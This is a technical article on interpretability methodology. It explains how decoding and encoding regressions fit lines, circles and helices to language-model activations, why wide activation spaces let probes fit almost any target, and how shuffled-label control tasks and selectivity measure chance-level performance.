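# Probe expressivity and control tasks when fitting shapes to high-dimensional activations

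## How a shape is fitted to activations

Interpretability researchers fit shapes to activations to study how a neural network represents a quantity. They pick a quantity with a natural order or cycle, such as the numbers from 0 to 99 or the days of the week, and collect the vectors that a language model computes when it processes each value. They then use regression to test whether those vectors trace a line, a circle or a helix. Papers often describe a good fit by saying that the model represents numbers on a helix, or weekdays on a circle. The regression supports a narrower claim, and how much narrower depends mostly on whether it predicted the shape from the activations or the activations from the shape, and on how many dimensions it could use.

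### Activations and their labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at each of its layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

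h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attn(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at token i after layer l, attn is the output of an attention block, which brings in information from token i and the tokens before it, and MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network. The running sum h is called the residual stream. It has 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three mid-sized open models often used in work on numbers.

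The dataset for a fit is a set of activations, each paired with a value the experimenter knows from writing the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark prompt the models with sums a + b, where a and b run from 0 to 99, and take the activation at the token for a. The indexing variable is a, which has 100 values. Attention does not draw on later tokens, so the activation at a cannot depend on b, and the 10,000 problems yield only 100 distinct activations per layer at that position. For weekdays, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with seven starting days and seven durations. These prompts give 49 activations at the weekday token but only seven values of the indexing variable.

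The variable does not have to appear in the prompt. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) read the activation at the final equals sign of an arithmetic problem and label it by either operand, the answer, one of the answer's digits or a carry. For addition, they try 51 such quantities. One activation therefore has many true labels, and a good number are correlated.

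### Shapes as basis functions

A shape enters the regression as a short list of functions of the value, its basis functions.

| Shape | Basis functions of the value a | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Line | a | 1 |
| Circle with period T | cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) | 2 |
| Helix | a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) | 3 |
| Helix with k periods | a, plus a cosine and a sine for each of T₁, …, Tₖ | 2k + 1 |

The period T is the number of steps in one full turn of the circle. With T = 7, the weekdays are evenly spaced around the circle, and Sunday is next to Monday. With T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 all land on the same point, and the linear term of the helix separates them. The number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine functions. One of these, sin(2πa/2), is zero at every whole number, so it adds nothing to the fit.

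An ordinary regression allows more shapes than names like "circle" and "helix" suggest. The fit may rotate the shape, stretch it along any axis or flatten it, so "circle" includes every ellipse. A helix fit also includes a straight line, because the coefficients on the cosine and sine can be zero. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses a stricter method. It compares activations labelled by a character count with an idealized helix and aligns the two by orthogonal Procrustes, which can rotate a template but cannot shear it.

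### Two regressions in opposite directions

Let X be the N × d matrix of activations, with one row per activation and one column per dimension. Let Φ be the N × m matrix of basis functions, with rows matching those of X. A fit can predict either matrix from the other. The names for the two directions come from neuroscience. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes encoding models, which predict brain responses from properties of the stimulus, and decoding models, which do the reverse.

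A decoding fit, which is what a probe does, finds a d × m matrix P that makes XP close to Φ. (Both regressions also fit a constant, omitted here.) For a circle in GPT-J, P would be 4,096 × 2, so each of the two coordinates would have 4,096 weights. Engels and colleagues first reduce the activations to five dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They then learn a 2 × 5 matrix (transposed relative to P) that maps each reduced activation to the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7).

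An encoding fit estimates an m × d matrix C such that ΦC is close to X. Each row of C is the direction in activation space along which the activation moves as the corresponding basis function changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit their helix this way, reducing the residual stream to 100 principal components and regressing those on the 2k + 1 basis functions. The full helix has a 100 × 9 coefficient matrix, so each predicted value is computed from nine weights rather than thousands.

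Both kinds of fit usually come with an R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An R² of 1 means exact prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. On held-out data, R² can be negative. Decoding and encoding fits divide by different variances. A decoding fit divides by the variance of the shape's coordinates, which the researcher computed from the labels. A high R² then means that some linear readout maps the activations close to their assigned points on the shape, but it doesn't measure what else the activations contain. An encoding fit divides by the variance of the activations themselves, so a high R² means that a curve of the chosen form can predict most of that variance from the label alone.

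### How the two can disagree

Take the ten digits and an imaginary model whose activations have three dimensions. Let the activation for digit a be

h(a) = ( cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), 3·(−1)ᵃ )

The third coordinate is +3 for even digits and −3 for odd ones. A decoding fit for the circle copies the first two coordinates, puts zero weight on the third, and gets an R² of exactly 1. The encoding fit gets an R² of only 0.10. Over the ten digits, the cosine and sine have variance ½ each and the third coordinate has variance 9, for a total of 10. The cosine and sine are uncorrelated with parity, so they account for only 1 of that 10. Anyone who plotted the points would see two small pentagons six units apart and would probably not think of a circle.

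| Basis functions | Decoding R² | Encoding R² |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, period 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Parity, (−1)ᵃ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Line, a | 0.66 | 0.06 |

In the bottom row, nothing in h(a) grows steadily with a, but a probe still decodes a line with an R² of 0.66. This is mostly because the sine is positive for the low digits and negative for the high ones.

Encoding R² can also be high when decoding R² is low. Suppose the activations were (a, 0, 0). An encoding fit with the helix functions would have an R² of 1, with zero coefficients on the cosine and sine. A decoding fit for the circle would have an R² of only 0.06 for the cosine and 0.57 for the sine. So a high encoding R² for a shape with several parts does not show that every part is there.

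Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give the general rule for activations written as a linear image of the target quantities plus a remainder uncorrelated with them. The encoding R² (they call it reverse R²) is the variance of the image divided by the combined variance of image and remainder, or 1/(1 + 9) for the ten digits. The remainder can be arbitrarily large without hurting the decoding fit, provided the readout can use a direction in which the remainder has no variance.

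Their experiments use vision models and simulations, not language models, but the simulation shows how much decoding and encoding scores can differ. They passed points in a square through a fixed random map and then through a two-layer network. With untrained, random weights, the decoding R² reached about 1 once the network was around 100 units wide, while the encoding R² levelled off near 0.2. They also trained networks of width 1,024 to output the original point. The decoding R² was 1.000 in every case, but the encoding R² was 0.99 when training penalized large weights and 0.78 when it did not.

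A low encoding R² also needs careful interpretation. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, where r is the number of independent target quantities. In the digit example, this ceiling is 0.95 for the circle, so an R² of 0.10 is low. But a residual stream may spread its variance over hundreds of directions, which makes the ceiling low for any two-dimensional shape. A circle could be real and still account for little of the variance in a vector that also encodes grammar, topic and position.

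The share of variance explained also depends on which activations are used. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, three principal components hold 96.8% of the variance of the mean activations, one mean per character count, whereas the R² of the idealized helix is a share of the variance over all individual tokens. Averaging removes most of the variation that the character count does not determine, so percentages for means tend to be higher and should not be compared with percentages for individual tokens. Sometimes even the direction of the regression is unclear. Kantamneni and Tegmark report an R² of 0.997 for a line fitted to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations, but their wording could mean that the regression predicted the numbers from the activations or the activations from the numbers.

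One remedy is to report both fits. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) does this for small transformers trained on random walks over a grid. At each stage, it tests whether quantities such as the walker's position can be decoded from the residual stream, and separately whether those quantities span the stream.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents a on a circle" can mean at least four things, which Kumar and colleagues call decodability, shape, ownership and causal use. They argue that a probe's accuracy establishes only decodability.

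A value is decodable if some readout recovers it from the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, so a failure does not show that the information is missing.

Activations have the shape of a curve if they lie on it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example in which decoding a value perfectly doesn't establish the shape. Let the activation for a value t be (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate is t, so a linear probe decodes t perfectly, but the activations trace a helix. This matters for editing activations, because moving along one fixed direction, as one would on a line, soon leaves the curve.

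Ownership means that the shape belongs to this variable and not to a correlated one. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 23 × 17 = 391, where the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21. If the activations encoded only the 21, a fit labelled by the last digit could still succeed. Their test removes the directions that related quantities occupy and fits the shape again. They count the shape as owned only if its statistical lead over a smooth baseline curve is larger in the second fit. Of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, 19% passed. The test can still wrongly count a shape as owned if the list of related quantities omits one that matters.

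Causal use means that the model's output depends on the shape. Regression on stored activations cannot establish this, because decoded information may play no part in the task (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024). Testing for causal use requires changing the activation and measuring the effect on the output. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the activation along the shape's directions with its average, the output shifted by more than their threshold in 41% of cases where the variable owned its shape and 42% of the others. So whether a variable owned its shape did not predict whether the model used the shape.

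In practice, a quantity can be decodable without passing all the tests for ownership. Before any preprocessing, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity were decodable. Of the 1,330 cases with an ownership verdict, only 46 passed all four tests. Kumar and colleagues regard this count as conservative because each case had to clear every threshold.

Decodability is thus easy to achieve, and most papers that report a circle or a helix are meant to show more than that. If a probe recovers the coordinates of a circle from the activations for 100 numbers, how much that good fit adds depends on whether the probe would have done any worse with 100 points scattered at random.

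## Why a wide activation space can decode almost any target

A linear probe with 4,096 inputs fits 100 points exactly, whether they lie along a circle or are scattered at random. It would still fit exactly if someone shuffled the labels, so that the activation for 7 was labeled 52. This follows from linear algebra, which also gives the average score for a meaningless target.

### Exact fits

Three points in a plane are enough to show the problem. Put them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and choose any three targets t₁, t₂ and t₃. The function

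f(x, y) = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)x + (t₃ − t₁)y

equals t₁ at the first point, t₂ at the second and t₃ at the third. The targets can be anything, because the function has three free numbers (two weights and a constant) and only three points to match. A fourth point in the plane would usually break the fit, and a third dimension would usually restore it.

The general case works the same way. Take n distinct activations and subtract their mean from each. The centred activations sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. Suppose they span all n − 1, and let X be the matrix with one centred activation per row. As the weights w vary, the predictions Xw fill an (n − 1)-dimensional space of lists of n numbers, and every list in it sums to zero. But the centred targets are exactly the lists of n numbers that sum to zero, and they also form an (n − 1)-dimensional space. The two spaces coincide. For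 every centred target y, some w therefore satisfies Xw = y, and the smallest such w is

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺y

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The constant in the regression puts the mean back.

A shape needs one such w per coordinate: one for a line, two for a circle and three for a helix. The decoding fit therefore has an R² of 1 for every shape, and the same 100 activations could be mapped onto an arbitrary outline equally well.

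The argument fails only if the activations span fewer than n − 1 dimensions. If they lay on a perfect circle and varied in no other way, they would span two dimensions, and a probe could not decode most other targets. In practice, a token's activation also reflects how common the token is, how it is spelled and much else, so the activations for 100 numbers should span all 99 dimensions.

### The average score of a shuffled target

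Researchers often reduce the activations to a few principal components before fitting. Let p be the number of dimensions the centred activations span after any such reduction. If p is below n − 1, a probe can no longer fit every target perfectly, but its average R² over all shuffles of the target values is still exactly p/(n − 1).

The proof needs only symmetry. Let H be the n × n matrix that projects a centred target y onto the p-dimensional space of possible predictions. Then

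R² = yᵀHy / yᵀy

Now average the matrix yyᵀ, whose entries are the products yᵢyⱼ, over all n! orderings of y. Every ordering counts equally, so the diagonal entries all have the same average, and so do the off-diagonal ones. Each row sums to zero, because y does. The only matrices of this kind are multiples of I − J/n, where I is the identity and J is the matrix of ones. The trace (the sum of the diagonal) settles which multiple: it is n − 1 for I − J/n and yᵀy for every ordering. The average of yyᵀ is therefore

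yᵀy/(n − 1) × (I − J/n)

and the average R² is trace(H)/(n − 1). The trace of a projection is the number of dimensions it projects onto, here p. The result holds for any activations and any target, and each coordinate of a circle or helix has the same average.

For the values 0 to 99, n − 1 is 99.

| Dimensions kept | Dimensions spanned, p | Average R² after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 99 | 1.00 |
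| 99 | 99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.20 |

Reducing 4,096 dimensions to 99 changes nothing here. If we treat a shuffled target as a random direction, the scores from single shufflings with 20 components scatter around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.30 would not be remarkable.

Statisticians have an old correction for this, the adjusted R²:

1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 1 − p)

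Adjusted R² averages exactly zero when the targets are shuffled. But when the number of predictors p reaches n − 1, where n is the number of samples, its formula becomes zero divided by zero, and no correction can fix the fit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations and got an R² of 0.997. One of their results suggests that this was a decoding fit, meaning that it predicted the number from the activations. When they added two numbers by adding their positions on the line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct. An R² of 0.997 for predicting the number implies a typical error of about 1.6, which would make roughly one sum in seven correct. If it was a decoding fit, a shuffled target would have scored an R² of 0.51, and the adjusted R² is 0.994. The fit is far above chance, so the activations do follow the order of the numbers,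 but they need not lie on a line, as the bump code below will show.

### Why more prompts do not help

In these formulas, n is the number of distinct values. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 addition problems contain only 100 distinct activations at the first number, each repeated 100 times. Repeating every row of a regression 100 times leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies both sums in the R² by 100, so the R² stays the same. The chance level for 20 components is therefore 20/99, or 0.20, whereas an experimenter who counted prompts would calculate 20/9,999, or 0.002.

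When the activation also depends on context, as it does at the equals sign at the end of a problem, prompts that share a value give different activations, and a probe has to find directions in which those differences cancel. More prompts make it harder to find such directions by chance. But the target still has only one entry per value, so a probe that can tell the values apart can produce any target. Suppose one linear readout gives 1 for prompts about 37 and 0 for all others, and every other number has a similar readout. Multiplying each readout by the label the shuffle assigned to its number and adding the results gives the shuffled target. With equal numbers of prompts per value, the average R² under shuffling equals the average R² over any n − 1 uncorrelated functions of the value. If a probe recovers such functions with an average R² of 0.9, shuffled targets will also average 0.9, whether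 there are 50 prompts per number or 5,000.

Context affects the decoding of some targets more than others. When a target varies along directions in which the mean activations barely differ, decoding it takes large weights, which also magnify the variation from context. A shape along the dominant directions can be decoded with smaller weights, so penalties on large weights, such as the one in ridge regression, favor it.

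Kumar and colleagues build the limit on n into their method. They compute the mean activation for each value and take the probe's directions from those means alone. A probe for a quantity with ten values, such as a digit, can therefore have at most nine directions, however many problems they run. The median probe in their study had nine directions.

Probes can also learn arbitrary labels for words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. They also trained probes on random tags, assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeping it wherever the word appeared. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. More text doesn't reveal that a probe has learned arbitrary tags, since it mostly repeats the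 same pairs of word and tag. Training on fewer sentences widened the gap in accuracy between real and random tags. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

### Labels and orderings

Probes that sort activations into two classes have their own version of this result, which Thomas Cover published in 1965. It counts how many of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points a flat boundary through the origin can separate in d dimensions, provided that no d or fewer of the points are linearly dependent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. If a separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so that labelling counts twice. Otherwise it counts once. This leads to C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n,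 d − 1), and then to

C(n, d) = 2 × [ C(n−1 choose 0) + C(n−1 choose 1) + … + C(n−1 choose d−1) ]

where "n−1 choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of n − 1. When n is at most d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. When n is 2d, it gives exactly half, which is why Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight. A constant term adds one weight. For the numbers 0 to 99, a linear probe with a constant can then separate every labelling in 99 dimensions, half of them in 49, and fewer than one in a billion in 20. Perfect separation thus disappears abruptly as dimensions are removed, while the average R² falls in proportion.

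A similar result applies to number lines. Cover's *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (1967) counts the orders in which n points can appear when projected onto a line. Four points in a plane allow 12 of the 24 possible orders. With n − 1 or more dimensions, all n! orders are possible. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions therefore has a direction for every ordering of the numbers 0 to 99, so finding one along which they appear in sequence is unsurprising.

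### Chance in the encoding direction

In an encoding fit, the m basis functions are the predictors, so the symmetry proof applies with m in place of p. Under shuffling, the basis functions therefore explain on average m/(n − 1) of the variance in each dimension of the activations, and the same fraction of the total variance. This fraction doesn't depend on the width of the residual stream. With n = 100, the chance level is 1/99, or about 0.01, for a line (m = 1) and about 0.02 for a circle (m = 2).

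The number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark has eight columns, not counting its period-2 sine, which is always zero, so chance is 8/99, or about 0.08. Correlated columns still count in full if neither is an exact copy of the other, as with the linear term and the period-100 sine, which have a correlation of −0.78 over the values 0 to 99. Chance reaches 1 only when the shape has 99 independent functions. The shape is then a saturated model, which reproduces the mean activation of every value, so its fit tests nothing.

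If context also changes the activations, the chance level is even lower, because basis functions of the value cannot explain differences between prompts that share a value. With equal numbers of prompts per value, the chance level is m/(n − 1) times the share of the total variance that lies between values. If that share is 30%, the helix has a chance level of 0.024.

Encoding fits are thus much harder to achieve by accident, but plots made from them can still look good by accident. Kantamneni and Tegmark show how well their helix fits by projecting the activations onto the fitted directions and plotting the coordinates. If the 100 activations were random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the helix would get an R² of about 0.08, but the vectors would be nearly perpendicular to one another. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the projection would return the basis functions themselves,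 and the points would form perfect circles. With random vectors, the points scatter around each circle by about a tenth of its radius, so a clean ring can appear even when R² is at chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark base their main argument on interventions, in which they put the fitted activation back into the model and measure the effect on its answer.

### Smooth codes, a second route to a good fit

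A natural check is to test the probe on values it has not seen, because an exact fit to the training values does not show that it will predict new ones correctly. Cover showed in 1964 that when there are no more training points than weights, there are always boundaries that agree on every training point but disagree about a new one. A probe that had only memorized 90 of 100 numbers could not be expected to place the other ten correctly.

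Yet a probe can pass this test even though the activations have a quite different shape. All it takes is that nearby values have similar activations and that the activations have enough dimensions. Take an imaginary model with 40 units, each of which responds to a small stretch of the number line:

hⱼ(a) = exp( −(a − cⱼ)² / 18 )

The centres cⱼ run from −9 to 108 in steps of 3. Each unit's activation is a bump that peaks at its own centre and has a standard deviation of 3, so neighbouring bumps overlap. With 40 dimensions for 100 numbers, most targets can't be interpolated exactly, and the average R² for a shuffled target is 40/99, or about 0.40.

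A probe for the line can give each unit a weight proportional to its centre:

a ≈ 0.40 × Σⱼ cⱼ hⱼ(a)

For a = 50, the most active units have centres at 51, 48, 54 and 45, and the weighted sum comes to 50.00. A probe for the period-10 circle can weight the units by the cosine and sine of their centres:

cos(2πa/10) ≈ 2.36 × Σⱼ cos(2πcⱼ/10) hⱼ(a)

and likewise for the sine. Across all the numbers from 0 to 99, the error is below 0.02 for the line and below 0.002 for the circle. The three readouts together make a helix. The weights do not depend on which numbers were in the training set, and a regression on 90 numbers has more than enough equations to find 40 weights. If the ten left-out numbers are scattered along the line, they too score close to 1.

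The activations lie on a curve that keeps bending into new dimensions, so none of these shapes describes them. It takes about a dozen principal components to capture 90% of the curve's variance. The distance between two activations depends only on how far apart their numbers are, and it soon stops growing. It is 0.31 for neighbours, 1.82 for numbers 10 apart, and 1.88 both for numbers 20 apart and for 0 and 99. On a line, the distance would keep growing, and on a period-10 circle, the activations for 0 and 10 would coincide.

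| Shape | Decoding R² | Encoding R² | Encoding chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Circle, period 100 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Circle, period 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Helix, period 10 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The encoding fits look much worse, which is expected because no three basis functions could account for more than 36% of this code's variance. The period-10 circle falls below its chance level. But the line and the period-100 circle exceed theirs by a factor of about eleven, because most of the variance in a smooth code is in functions that change slowly with the value. Shuffling the values destroys the smoothness along with the shape. Beating a shuffled baseline therefore shows that nearby numbers have similar activations, and several incompatible shapes can beat it on the same code.

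The bump code would also pass one of the checks that Kantamneni and Tegmark took as evidence of a true nonlinear manifold. They fitted a period-100 helix to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projected the ten held-out numbers into the fitted space. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

The limits of a smooth code suggest better tests. The bumps are three apart, so the code cannot follow a pattern that repeats in fewer than six steps, such as the period-5 and period-2 parts of the number helix. The probe would also fail if a whole block, such as 80 to 99, were left out of training, because the units for those numbers would be almost inactive. A real line would continue through the missing block. In GPT-J, the distances between number activations rise and fall with a period of ten, which no bump code of this kind would produce.

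Bumps are one example of a principle that Kutluozen and colleagues state for random features, which are fixed, randomly chosen nonlinear functions of the input. Each family of random features can approximate a certain space of functions. For any target in that space and any tolerated error, a linear readout will almost certainly meet the tolerance if the width is large enough, even if the features were chosen without regard to the target.

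The width needed depends on the network. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough to decode two coordinates. Results were less extreme for DINOv3, a pretrained vision model with 768-dimensional features. Kutluozen and colleagues decoded the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an average R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned the ridge penalty. Training the network therefore improved decoding, but the probe could explain about two-thirds of the variance without it.

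### Readout geometry and activation geometry

In the bump code, the weights for the line all lie along one direction, while the activations curve through a dozen directions. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for a real language model in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. As the mean μ varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a smooth but strongly curved path.

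Sarfati and colleagues then trained a linear probe at each layer to tell nine values of μ apart. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15. We can't infer anything about the order of the nine values from accuracy alone, because such a classifier would do just as well if the classes were relabelled. They therefore compared the probe's weight vectors, one per value of μ. Neighbouring values had similar vectors, and a few directions accounted for most of the differences among them, even though the activations were highly curved. They stress that this geometry describes which directions matter for telling values apart, not where the activations are.

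Their illustration is a helicoid, the surface of a spiral ramp, with activations spread all over it. If the class of a point depends only on its position along one horizontal axis, parallel planes separate the classes, and all the probe vectors point the same way. A different assignment of classes on the same ramp may need planes at different angles, so the probe vectors span two dimensions. The activations are the same in both cases, so the difference in probe geometry comes entirely from the labels. Similarly, when a decoding fit finds a ring, the ring comes from the cosine and sine in the target, and the activations only need to vary in a way that lets the probe decode those two values.

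Sarfati and colleagues also ran tests whose results depend on where the activations are. They trained a probe to separate μ = 300 from μ = 350 and applied it to other pairs of μ values 50 apart. If μ ran along a straight line, the same direction should have separated those pairs too. Instead, accuracy fell as the new pair moved further from the training pair.

They then edited the activations from μ = 300 toward μ = 700. Moving in a straight line between the two mean activations raised the model's predictions, but when the mean of those predictions reached 500, they were much too spread out. Following the curve through the intermediate activations kept the spread much closer to the correct value of 100.

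## Control tasks, shuffled values and selectivity

The chance levels above hold for a plain regression with every choice fixed in advance. In practice, the researcher may try every layer, tune a penalty on large weights, choose a number of principal components and search for the best period, and no simple formula gives the chance level after all those choices. A control task measures it directly, by running the same analysis on meaningless labels and recording the score.

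### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks for probes that read grammar from a language model. Their random part-of-speech tags, described above, have the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can learn them because each word always gets the same tag. But knowing the tag of "pizza" doesn't help predict the tag of "rental", so the probe has to learn each word's tag separately.

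A control task also needs the same kind of output as the real task. In their second task, the probe had to find the position of each word's grammatical head. Sentences differ in length, so the control could not assign each word a fixed random position. It instead assigned each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For a circle, the control labels must likewise place every value on the circle.

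Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for tagging from ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Constraint | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | None (1,000 units) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
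| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that even the 0.1 may come from the probe's own expressivity. The network's errors fit this reading, since it often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. They guess that the network picked up signs of plurality and signs of a proper name separately and combined them, which the linear probe is less able to do.

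In their study of regularization, limiting the rank of the weight matrix or the number of hidden units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did the same, though mainly on the second task. On that task, the one-layer network's selectivity rose from −0.7 to 6.2, while its accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3% to 90.5%. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was the most popular regularizer for probes at the time. It helped some linear probes but slightly lowered the selectivity of the networks on tagging. No method worked across a broad range of settings. Researchers usually tune a regularizer until training and test accuracy agree on the real task, but a probe that meets this standard can still be able to learn almost any labels.

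Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe uses this. The same could happen with numbers. If the R² of a helix peaks in an early layer, that may be because the layer separates the number tokens most cleanly. In that case, the R² of a shuffled helix will peak there too.

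### Shuffling the values of a shape

The same design applies to shapes, with the value taking the place of the word. The procedure for prompts about the numbers 0 to 99 is as follows.

1. Draw a random permutation of the 100 distinct values. If it sends 37 to 52, relabel every activation for 37 as 52.
2. Compute the shape's coordinates from the new labels.
3. Rerun the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, the number of components, the tuning of penalties and the search over periods.
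4. Record the R² that the analysis would have reported.
5. Repeat these steps many times, for example 999.

The real R² minus the average shuffled R² is the regression form of selectivity. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least the real R²) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator counts the true labelling as one of the possible orderings, so p can never be zero. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies the same correction with 10,000 permutations. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. With only seven weekdays, the small number of distinct arrangements limits how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles one runs.

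Hewitt and Liang drew each word's tag independently. A permutation is better for a shape, because independent draws would put several numbers on the same point and leave other points empty. A permutation keeps all 100 points of the shape and changes only which activation goes with which point.

A write-up should report both the p-value and the difference between the real R² and the average shuffled R², since either can mislead alone. Suppose a line fitted to 20 principal components of the activations for 100 numbers has an R² of 0.40. Lines fitted to shuffled values average 0.20, and only about one in a thousand reaches 0.40. The p-value is therefore about 0.001, even though shuffled values give half the real R² on average. With 99 components, the probe scores 1 on the real values and on every shuffle, so the difference is 0 and p is 1. In code, rounding will make those scores differ in the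 last decimal places, so they should be treated as ties when counting the shuffles that score at least as high as the real values.

Step 3 is the easiest to skip, and skipping it can make noise look significant. Suppose a researcher runs an encoding fit on a single principal component of the number activations, trying circles that make every whole number of turns from 1 to 49 over the range and keeping the best. If we treat the shuffled component as random noise, a circle chosen in advance explains 0.02 of its variance on average, but the best of the 49 explains 0.09. An R² of 0.10 has a p-value of 0.006 when every shuffle uses the winning period from the real data, but about 0.27 when every shuffle gets its own search. Searching over layers has a similar but milder effect, because neighbouring layers give similar scores.

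### Rows, values and held-out values

Many software packages shuffle labels row by row, so two activations with the same value can receive different labels. This makes the control much too easy to beat when values repeat. In the addition prompts of Kantamneni and Tegmark, the 100 identical activations for each number would receive 100 unrelated labels. No function of the activation can fit them all, and a probe can do no better than predict their average, which is close to the overall mean. Even a probe that can fit every possible labelling of the numbers gets an R² of only 99/9,999, or about 0.01, on this control. Its selectivity would seem to be 0.99, when it is actually zero.

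Hewitt and Liang draw the same distinction. Earlier work assigned random labels to individual examples to test whether a neural network can memorize noise, whereas their control tasks assign a random label to each word type, which gives the probe a rule to learn.

Row-by-row shuffling is still in use. Zeng and Wang had language models play a game in which the correct responses depend on a hidden context that switches without notice. They sorted the activations into eight conditions with 15 trials each. To find the chance level for decoding, they shuffled the labels of individual trials, so trials from the same condition could get different labels. They also decoded all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into two groups of four. Only four of these correspond to a named variable, such as the context. The other 31 are the stricter control because they relabel whole conditions.

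On held-out values, the shuffled score behaves differently. The probe has never seen the held-out numbers, and their shuffled labels have no connection to the labels it was trained on. Its predictions are therefore unrelated to the targets, and their R² is roughly

R² ≈ − (average squared distance of the predictions from the mean) / (variance of the targets)

A heavily regularized probe that always predicts the mean scores about 0, and one whose predictions vary as much as the targets scores about −1.

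Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, had this problem with probes on two Pythia models. Five of their tasks are regressions on word statistics, such as the log-probability of a token given the previous one. They split the data so that no token, pair or triple in the test set appeared in the training set. The control R² was negative throughout the models' training. Subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real score, and for some tasks higher than 1, the maximum possible R².

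So on held-out values, subtracting the control score adds nothing useful, and it is clearer to report the two scores side by side. The control is still worth running, because a clearly positive score would show that information about the held-out labels had leaked into the fit. Selectivity is most informative on new prompts that contain values from training, where a probe can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest.

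A negative R² can also result from a constant term that hasn't finished training. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, the predicted log-probabilities had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones but an R² of −2.99. The targets averaged −6.93, and the optimizer had taken too few steps for the constant term to reach that value. When they subtracted the training mean from the targets, the R² rose to 0.83. Anyone who trains a probe by gradient descent should rule out this problem before interpreting a negative R².

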